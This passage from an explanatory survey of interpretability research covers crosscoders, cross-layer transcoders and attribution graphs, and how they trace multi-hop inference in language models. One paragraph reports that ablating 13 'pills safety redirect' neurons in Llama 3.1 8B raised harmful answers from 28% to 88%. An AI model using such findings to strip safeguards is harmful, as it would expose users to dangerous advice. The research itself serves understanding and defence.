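With the same total number of features, the crosscoders had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But each crosscoder feature takes more compute to train. A crosscoder with 10,000 features has 18 encoders and 18 decoders of that size, so training it takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 in total. At large compute budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as SAEs to reach the same loss.

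The crosscoders' clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. For the same reconstruction error, they had far fewer active features across all 18 layers than SAEs trained on each layer, because a persistent concept counted once instead of once per layer. Researchers could in principle get the same result by training SAEs and then grouping features that are active on the same tokens, but the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

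Lindsey and colleagues tried to save compute by restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss fell fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so they did not find the medium-sized window they had hoped for, which would give most of the benefit for much less compute. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones, but slightly less efficiently than SAEs. They needed three to four times as many features as acausal crosscoders to perform similarly.

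The lack of an ideal window makes sense given how features were spread over the layers. In a random sample of 50 features, most had decoder norms that peaked at one layer. The norms often declined gradually on either side, and many features had substantial norms at most or all layers. This could be a sign of cross-layer superposition, or one layer may produce a feature and the next amplify it.

A feature's direction also tends to change from layer to layer, which Lindsey and colleagues call feature drift. These directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but most drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature's norm stayed large. One feature was present throughout the model, but its direction changed rapidly. If a Texas feature behaved like this, steering with its layer-5 direction at layer 15 might have very little effect.

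Drift also suggests that layers do more than pass features along unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before an MLP and rebuild both that activation and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For features present in both, the two directions were positively correlated, but only weakly on average. MLPs appear to copy many features onto new directions without otherwise changing them.

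Features present only in the output are more interesting for studying inference, because the MLP has apparently just computed them. Researchers can estimate what produced such a feature by comparing its encoder direction with the decoder direction of each feature active before the MLP, then multiplying each result by that earlier feature's strength. One new feature was active on words for uniqueness, and its main inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". This is a simple generalisation, but researchers could also use the method to look for the inputs to "Austin".

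### Features that depend on one or two layers

A feature can have large decoder norms at many layers even if its strength depends on only one or two. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested for this by setting each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and measuring the change in each feature's strength. For each feature, they divided the sum of these changes by the largest one. This ratio, called "functional coherence", is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and equals the number of layers if it depends equally on all of them. For example, suppose removing one of eight layers changes a feature's strength by 90%, removing another changes it by 60%, and removing any of the other six changes it by 5%. The functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 0.9 = 2.

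One study trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight places in the middle layers of each of four small models. For a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, the average functional coherence was about 2. The same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7, so the norms overstated how many layers a typical feature depended on.

The concepts may have been present at more than two layers. Neighbouring layers are so similar that the encoder can read a concept from one and the decoder can still rebuild the others fairly well. A large decoder norm for Texas at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that layer 8 had any effect on the Texas feature's strength.

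Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to produce factorized masked crosscoders, or fmxcoders. Factorization builds the matrices for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so a feature's directions at different layers are no longer independent. Masking sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability during training, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct every layer. A feature that depends on only one layer then fails whenever that layer is missing. Neither change alone increased functional coherence, but together they roughly doubled it.

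They also tested how well features identified the class of a text, such as its language or topic. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
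| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The best classification scores came without masking, even though functional coherence rose only with masking. The improvement in classification therefore came from factorization, and features that depend on more layers are not necessarily better classifiers.

The standard crosscoders also reconstructed activations worse than the SAEs, with about twice the squared error on Gemma-2-2B (3.29 compared with 1.58). This is compatible with the 18-layer result, which compared the two tools with the same total number of features. Demou and colleagues instead trained both tools with the same settings, which would give eight SAEs eight times as many features as one crosscoder. An fmxcoder without masking reduced the error to 2.03.

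Masking seemed to help with finding concepts. A language model judge classified 405 features of the standard Gemma-2-2B crosscoder as semantic, and 3,319 of the fmxcoder with masking. A feature that was active on US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge isn't always reliable at telling semantic features from surface patterns, and their main results come from one training run per model and variant. Still, a Texas feature from a standard crosscoder probably needs checking beyond its decoder norms.

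### How much the features explain by themselves

Even an accurate list of features doesn't explain how a model computes "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital". *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this gap using compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding the model. A good explanation of the model should make a shorter proof possible. The study therefore examines what could be proved about a model's performance using only a crosscoder.

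The proof goes through the model one layer at a time. It limits the difference between the real activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction at each layer:

error(*l*) ≤ *K*(*l*) × error(*l*−1) + ‖*F*(*h*′(*l*−1)) − *h*′(*l*)‖

*F* is the real layer's computation, and *K*(*l*) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The last term compares the layer's output on the reconstructed activation with the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. If *K* were 2 and each layer added an error of 0.1, the limit would grow from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers. Current crosscoders have such large errors that the limit for a whole model is too high to be useful.

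Some of the error comes from interactions between features. An MLP neuron adds the contributions of all active features before it applies its nonlinear function, so its output can differ from the sum of what each feature would produce alone. Suppose a neuron uses ReLU with an offset of −1.5 and receives 1 from "Texas" and 1 from "capital". It outputs 0.5, although either feature alone would produce 0. A neuron like this could help combine two facts, but a list of active features wouldn't show that interaction.

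The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the feature that contributed most to a neuron accounted for 30% of the total contribution from all features. In the second layer, keeping only that feature at each neuron and token preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training with a penalty on all the other contributions raised this to 63%, so some of the interaction between features depends on how the crosscoder is trained. Stronger penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

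Performance also depended heavily on depth. On a scale where 0% is performance with all of a layer's features removed and 100% is the original model's performance, reconstructions using every feature averaged more than 90% in the first layer but only 13% in the last. These figures come from a very small model, and the explicit measure of interaction covers only MLPs, but they are still a good reason to study how features combine as well as which ones are active.

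### When did the concept arise?

To count as a step of inference, an intermediate result must appear before the answer. An acausal crosscoder is poorly suited to testing this within a forward pass because it gives the Texas feature a single activation strength for all layers. The feature's decoder norms differ between layers but are the same for every prompt, so they show which layers usually represent Texas rather than when it arose in the Dallas prompt.

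Suppose a Texas feature has a decoder norm of 1 at layers 8 and 12. In one prompt, the model represents Texas with a strength of 2 at both layers. In another, which describes Dallas without naming it, the model identifies the state later, so the strength is 0 at layer 8 and 4 at layer 12. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best single strength *z* for the second prompt minimises (0 − *z*)² + (4 − *z*)², which gives *z* = 2. The crosscoder would therefore assign the same strength to both prompts, although the reconstruction error would be larger for the second.

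A crosscoder could avoid this by learning one feature for when Texas appears in early layers and another for when it first appears in later ones, but it would then lose some of the simplicity that makes it useful. A researcher could also compare the activation at each layer with the feature's decoder direction there. That would use the crosscoder only to find directions, and other features with similar directions could distort the result.

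There is some evidence that the same feature is active at different layers for different tokens. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single ordinary SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer as a separate example. Unlike a crosscoder, this SAE uses the same feature directions at every layer but calculates a new strength for each feature at each layer. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected features to become active at some layer and stay active.

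Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers. In Pythia models, the variance of the layers at which a feature was active on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens. Drift may explain part of this result, since a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer would move from one feature to another. They tried to correct for drift by first translating each layer's activations into a form closer to the final layer's. The features then spread over the layers somewhat more on individual prompts, but the overall pattern remained. They had originally considered joining the activations from all layers into one vector, as an acausal crosscoder in effect does, but abandoned the idea because it would make the flow of information hard to follow.

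This limitation is less serious for a chain of thought. A crosscoder still gives each token its own feature strengths, and the model finishes the forward pass for one written token before it starts the next. If a Texas feature is active several tokens before the model writes "Austin", the feature clearly came first. Token order is less informative within a prompt because the model processes the tokens in parallel. For example, a late layer at "Dallas" can't influence an early layer at "is".

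Causal designs recover some of the missing information about the order in which features form. A weakly causal feature that reads layer 8 depends on the activation at that layer, not on later ones. If a Texas feature reads layer 8 and an Austin feature reads layer 15, their activity is evidence that the model represented Texas by layer 8. The Texas representation may have formed earlier, and the decoder only predicts that it is still present at layer 12. Strictly causal features show more closely where a representation is computed because they predict what MLPs add to the residual stream.

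Residualized SAEs, or ReSAEs, are another way to separate new information from old. Poduval and colleagues subtract the part of a later activation that they can predict from an earlier one, then train an SAE on what remains. Replacing the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions, each computed from the original activations, raised the model's prediction loss from 2.260 to 2.398 at the least sparse setting. Ordinary SAEs raised it more, even though they explained more of the total variance. When each replacement also affected the input to the next, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs only with at least 160 active features per token at each layer. If a matrix can predict "Texas" from "Dallas", the subtraction might also remove the inference step that a researcher is looking for.

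Causal crosscoders simplify both the order of features and the paths between them. Suppose one feature reads layer 1 and helps reconstruct every later layer, while another reads layer 10. If the first feature's contribution at layer 10 activates the second, a researcher can draw an arrow directly between them, skipping the intermediate layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this description probably differs from the model's actual causal mechanism, and they leave open how to verify it. For example, the first feature might reach layer 10 only because an MLP at layer 5 copies it onto a new direction. Damaging that MLP would break the connection, even though the diagram shows no step at layer 5.

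## How features are linked into a causal graph of one answer

Suppose an SAE lists "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" among the active features when a model completes the Dallas prompt. The list looks the same whether the model used "Texas" to reach "Austin" or took the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which features caused which others, and which affected the answer.

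Circuit tracing, a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), builds an attribution graph for one prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly features, and its edges estimate how much each feature drives another. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question, makes a medical diagnosis and does several other tasks.

### Transcoders in place of MLPs

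SAE features are hard to connect through the MLPs between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They address this with transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. Transcoder features approximate the MLP's computation, while SAE features describe what is in an activation.

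Ameisen and colleagues use a strictly causal crosscoder, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one feature can write to the outputs of several MLPs:

*f*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*l*)*h*(*l*))

*m*′(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*)*f*(1) + *D*(2→*l*)*f*(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*f*(*l*)

Here *m*′(*l*) is the predicted MLP output at layer *l*, and *D*(1→*l*) contains the decoder directions that layer-1 features use to write to layer *l*. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes stronger, so it does little to shrink features that are already very active.

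Letting features write to many layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. However, CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take more than 3,800 hours.

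### A replacement model for one prompt

A "replacement model" uses the CLT's predictions in place of all the real MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. Its errors build up because each layer receives input that is already slightly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested a CLT with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, using text in which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's in 50% of cases.

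A substitute that gives a different answer half the time can't reliably explain the original answer, so the researchers build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. First, they freeze the attention weights, and the numbers each layer uses to rescale its input, at their values from the original forward pass. Second, they add back the exact difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and which nobody can label.

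With both adjustments, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

### One edge and one path

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then a simple product:

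edge(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

The source feature's strength on this prompt is *a*(*s*), and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the "virtual weight" between the source and target features. To calculate the virtual weight, researchers take the dot product of the target's encoder direction with the source's decoder direction at each layer the source writes to before the target reads, then add these products up. If the features are on different tokens, the calculation also includes how the fixed attention carries information between them. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold.

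Here is an example with invented numbers. A Texas feature and a "say Austin" feature, which makes the token "Austin" more likely, are both active on the last token of the Dallas prompt. The Texas feature has a strength of 4 and writes to three layers before "say Austin" reads. The dot products of its decoder directions at those layers with the encoder direction of "say Austin" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. They sum to a virtual weight of 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error node 0.5, for a total score of 4.

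A Dallas feature with a strength of 5 connects to Texas with a virtual weight of 0.6, so that edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3. An error node supplies the remaining 1 of Texas's strength of 4. Dallas therefore accounts for 3/4 of Texas, and Texas accounts for 1/2 of "say Austin", so the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 3/8 of "say Austin". Removing the Dallas feature should reduce Texas from 4 to 1 and the edge from Texas to "say Austin" from 2 to 0.5. The score of "say Austin" would then fall from 4 to 2.5, a drop of 3/8.

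This prediction assumes that the Texas feature stays above its threshold. If the threshold were 1.5, a score of 1 would switch the feature off, and "say Austin" would fall to 2. An attribution graph is therefore exact for the local replacement model on the original prompt, but less reliable for large changes to it.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues extend the calculation of path shares to the whole graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix *A* contains the results, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

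*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*A* covers single edges, *A*² covers two-edge paths such as the one from Dallas through Texas, and so on. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

People then label the remaining features by hand and put those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings, but only the first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated them as one node. In the finished diagram, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their own initial, which promote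 the "say DAG" node.

Supernodes also help with feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. But grouping is a matter of judgement, and the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting nodes, such as features for "this is a math problem".

### Testing the graph in the original model

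At this stage the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers call a CLT faithful if its outputs match the original model's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Researchers therefore intervene on features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

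For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, when the same reasoning (6 + 6) would predict 92. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but it didn't reliably predict the new digit.

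Interventions on CLT features are complicated because each feature writes to several layers. If a researcher changes a feature's contribution to layer 2, some of that change may carry through to layer 3. Changing the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well would count part of the effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this double counting. The researcher chooses a range of layers, calculates the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and holds them at those values during the forward pass. Later layers run normally, except that Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed throughout.

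As a result, some interventions agree with the graph by construction. In the invented example, if a researcher sets the Dallas feature to zero in every layer up to the one where the Texas feature reads its input, the Texas score must fall by exactly 3. The researcher has removed the same vectors that produced the edge of 3, and nothing in those layers can change in response. This would happen even if the graph were wrong about the rest of the model. Whether "say Austin" then falls depends on the real MLPs in later layers, which might not respond to the Texas feature or might get the same information elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the model's actual output as the most important check.

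Researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original strength, because setting them to zero has too little effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a group of features can influence the answer, but they make it hard to say how much the group did in the original run.

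### How closely the replacement follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues measured an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's CLT and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which had 30 million features. An average of 88 features were active per token in the first CLT and 235 in the second.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The more lenient completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. One representative graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With separate transcoders for each layer, the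 scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning also lowers completeness. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

These scores don't measure whether the mechanisms are the same, so the researchers also tested the graphs with interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted from the graph. Some of this agreement may have been automatic because they used constrained patching over a few layers.

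In a broader test, researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects inside each. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths in an attribution graph warrant more confidence than long ones.

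### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model computed.

One of the main reasons these graphs fail is that they hold attention fixed. A graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model knew 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, addresses this gap.

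Error nodes can also hide important steps. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested what happens when a model changes but its CLT doesn't. After researchers edited a single fact in a model, the median replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. A graph can therefore have a good completeness score even when error nodes account for much of how the model handles the fact under study.

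By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If the model wrongly recognises a name and makes up an answer, that is partly because these features were inactive. To include such features, researchers must already suspect that they matter, or find them by comparing two similar prompts.

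The most serious problem for studying inference, already raised for causal crosscoders, is that an edge may not exist in the original model, which reaches the same result through intermediate steps. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders suggested that Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over many layers, but the CLT's graph doesn't show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested CLTs on a toy model whose true computation was known. The CLTs sometimes replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

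In the Dallas prompt, the equivalent error would be a Dallas feature that writes "Austin" directly to a late layer, even though the model itself uses Texas as an intermediate step. A missing intermediate step in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. Comparing the graph with one from separate transcoders can help, since the two kinds sometimes differ sharply for the same behaviour.

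### Open tools

Anthropic's CLTs aren't public, but other researchers can use the method on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds graphs from existing transcoders, displays them and runs interventions. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. To test it, they repeated the experiment of replacing Texas with California, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. They had to multiply the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. In another test, suppressing features for Spanish made the model continue a Spanish sentence in English.

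Training a CLT is harder than using one. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for training CLTs and trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, and compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. Both are higher than the scores of Anthropic's representative graph, but the models and prompts were different. Draye and colleagues also tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable.

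According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, several groups have independently implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Others have applied it to new questions. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on five languages share features across those languages in their middle layers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a written reasoning step is correct.

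### Grouping features automatically

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, which makes it difficult to study more than a few prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from texts that activate it, then sort the descriptions into groups called supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups were at least about as easy to interpret as the human ones. The test was how well another language model could use a group's description to pick out the group's features and texts.

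They also tried 100 two-hop questions about capitals, using Gemma-2-2B. The method found a supernode for the bridge entity in the graphs for 97 of them. Two of the other three graphs contained features for it that the method missed. Suppressing the bridge supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. The method ignores where features are and how they connect, so it can group two features with similar descriptions even if they do different things.

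In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they behave on a few related prompts. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt. On other prompts it also activated on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labelled it "say capital". They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B by suppressing the features for one entity and strengthening those for another, without holding attention fixed.

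For US states, 72.8% of 2,450 swaps produced the capital of the new state. The rate was 0.7% with random features from the same layers and 4.2% with the most influential features in the graph, so the labels clearly helped. In a smaller comparison with Dallas as the target, groups made automatically worked for 40 of 49 states and groups made by people worked for 38. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, although they did the same for the random features. The success rate also varied widely by subject. It was 77.8% for book authors but 18.9% for painters' first names, and Birardi and Paulo couldn't tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the CLT was responsible.

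*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated the whole process, using a model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It grouped neurons that depended on the same input tokens and had similar effects on the output. The paper compared automatic descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had selected in a Dallas graph. Each description was scored by how well a language model could use it to predict the group's measured behaviour. Automatic descriptions of which inputs mattered did about as well as the expert's (average correlations of 0.77 for automatic and 0.78 for expert), and automatic descriptions of effects on the output did better (0.81 and 0.65).

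They then applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that the system had labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

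## Multi-hop inference inside a single forward pass

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" through Texas or by a memorised shortcut. They concluded that it uses both routes at once.

### From Dallas to Austin

The main features in the graph form five groups. "Dallas" and "capital" features respond to words in the prompt, while "Texas" features represent something the prompt never mentions. "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features make particular tokens more likely. Three paths lead to the answer:

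- "Dallas" activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital", which also activates "say Austin".
- "Dallas" activates "say Austin" directly, which is the shortcut.

If the first two paths are real, suppressing a group should weaken the groups that follow it and leave the other path unchanged. That is roughly what happened. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas".

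Suppressing "Dallas" also made the model name the capitals of other states, while suppressing "say a capital" made it give completions that weren't capitals. In a Neuronpedia demonstration with almost the same prompt, suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", as if it had stopped after the first hop.

To find California features that could replace the Texas ones, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This produced a matching graph with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding positions. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

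Swaps to several other places also worked, but places that weren't US states needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. The second hop may therefore be partly specialised for US states, although the word "state" in the prompt could also have made the other swaps harder.

### How strong is the evidence for Texas?

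The Dallas case fits the condition that the intermediate result comes first well, because the graph's edges run from earlier computation to later and the Texas features feed "say Austin". The labels also held up on a second prompt, about Oakland, where the researchers found the same roles in the graph.

The swap to Sacramento is the strongest evidence, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 2 from "Texas" and 1 through a direct shortcut from "Dallas". Setting "Texas" to zero would leave 1, showing that the shortcut supplied a third of the input. Lindsey and colleagues instead set features to negative multiples of their original strength. At −2 times, "Texas" would contribute −4, outweighing the shortcut and bringing the total to −3. The experiment shows that the Texas route can decide the answer,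 even if the shortcut normally contributes a lot.

Surface wording is the least settled of the four conditions, because "Dallas" alone may activate the Texas features. Consistent with this, they stayed active when the researchers suppressed "capital". A prompt such as "the mayor of Dallas is" would show whether the Texas features are equally active when the answer doesn't depend on the state. If they are, the first hop is an automatic association that the model then uses when the question requires it.

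### Nine as an intermediate result

A model that computes an intermediate result must also avoid giving it as the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 27. The graph contains features for adding 4 and 5, which by default push the model to output 9. Other features represent the type of expression, and when these indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the addition features also activate later features that use 9 as an input.

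The steps occur in the right order, but the evidence is otherwise weaker than in the Dallas case. Lindsey and colleagues report no intervention on this prompt. A good test would replace the "4 + 5" features with "4 + 4" features and check whether the answer becomes 24. The prompt also contains 4, 5 and the plus sign, so the "4 + 5" features might be active whether or not the model uses the sum of 4 and 5.

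Academic citations provide a better test of whether arithmetic features take part in longer inferences. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. The citation doesn't state when the journal began, so the model had to supply one of the numbers itself. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18.

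These labels may still simplify what the model does. According to a joint review on Neuronpedia by researchers from several laboratories, other work suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs break that helix into separate features for particular combinations of numbers. The review also describes a graph as an "execution trace", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

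### Swapping bridge entities on many questions

One prompt can't show how often models take an intermediate step. Patel and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions, 50 about US states and 50 about other countries, and found groups of bridge-entity features for 97 of them. Doubling the strength of these features made the correct answer more likely, even on questions the model had originally got wrong. In those cases, the model seems to have represented the bridge entity without using it enough. These results call for some caution because the language model that grouped the features could see the prompt, so it could guess which bridge entity to look for, although it was told to name groups only from the feature descriptions.

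Birardi and Paulo tested swaps on a larger scale, also in Gemma-2-2B. Their best-case success rate for state capitals was 72.8%, but these swaps often included features for the new capital itself. Such a swap can succeed by promoting the answer directly, so its success is weak evidence about the bridge entity.

The table shows their results for each type of feature, as the percentage of swaps at the default strength that produced the new answer. For a state capital question, the input is the city, the bridge is the state and the answer is the capital.

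| Question | Input only | Bridge only | Answer only | Bridge and answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 8.3 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 43.6 | 31.5 |
| Authors of books | 8.9 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 |
| Founders of companies | 0.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
| Painters' first names | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The "bridge only" column shows the closest equivalent to replacing Texas with California. This swap worked about a quarter of the time on state capitals and almost never on paintings. It worked best on questions that name a character and ask for the author, where swapping the book features was far more effective than swapping the author features.

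A swap can fail even if the model uses the bridge entity. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the company behind Windows to the one behind Oculus, the model began naming the "Rift", an Oculus headset, instead of the founder. The features labelled as the company apparently represented its product. The hardest states to swap in, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, had capitals that the model was often unlikely to name even without an intervention.

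The experiment also shows why suppressing the original answer is weak evidence by itself. In three of the four subjects, random sets of features suppressed that answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer.

Transcoders can misrepresent how a model gets from one step to the next, so it helps that studies of individual neurons found a similar structure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 state-capital questions through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It identified a "say a capital" group of neurons in layers 17, 21 and 23 whose automatically generated descriptions specifically mention capitals. *ACE* (2025), which studied fact editing in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, found that some neurons activate others in sequence along a chain of facts.

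### Shortcuts

State capitals are a poor test of how much models rely on intermediate steps, because models can easily learn direct associations between cities such as Dallas and Austin.

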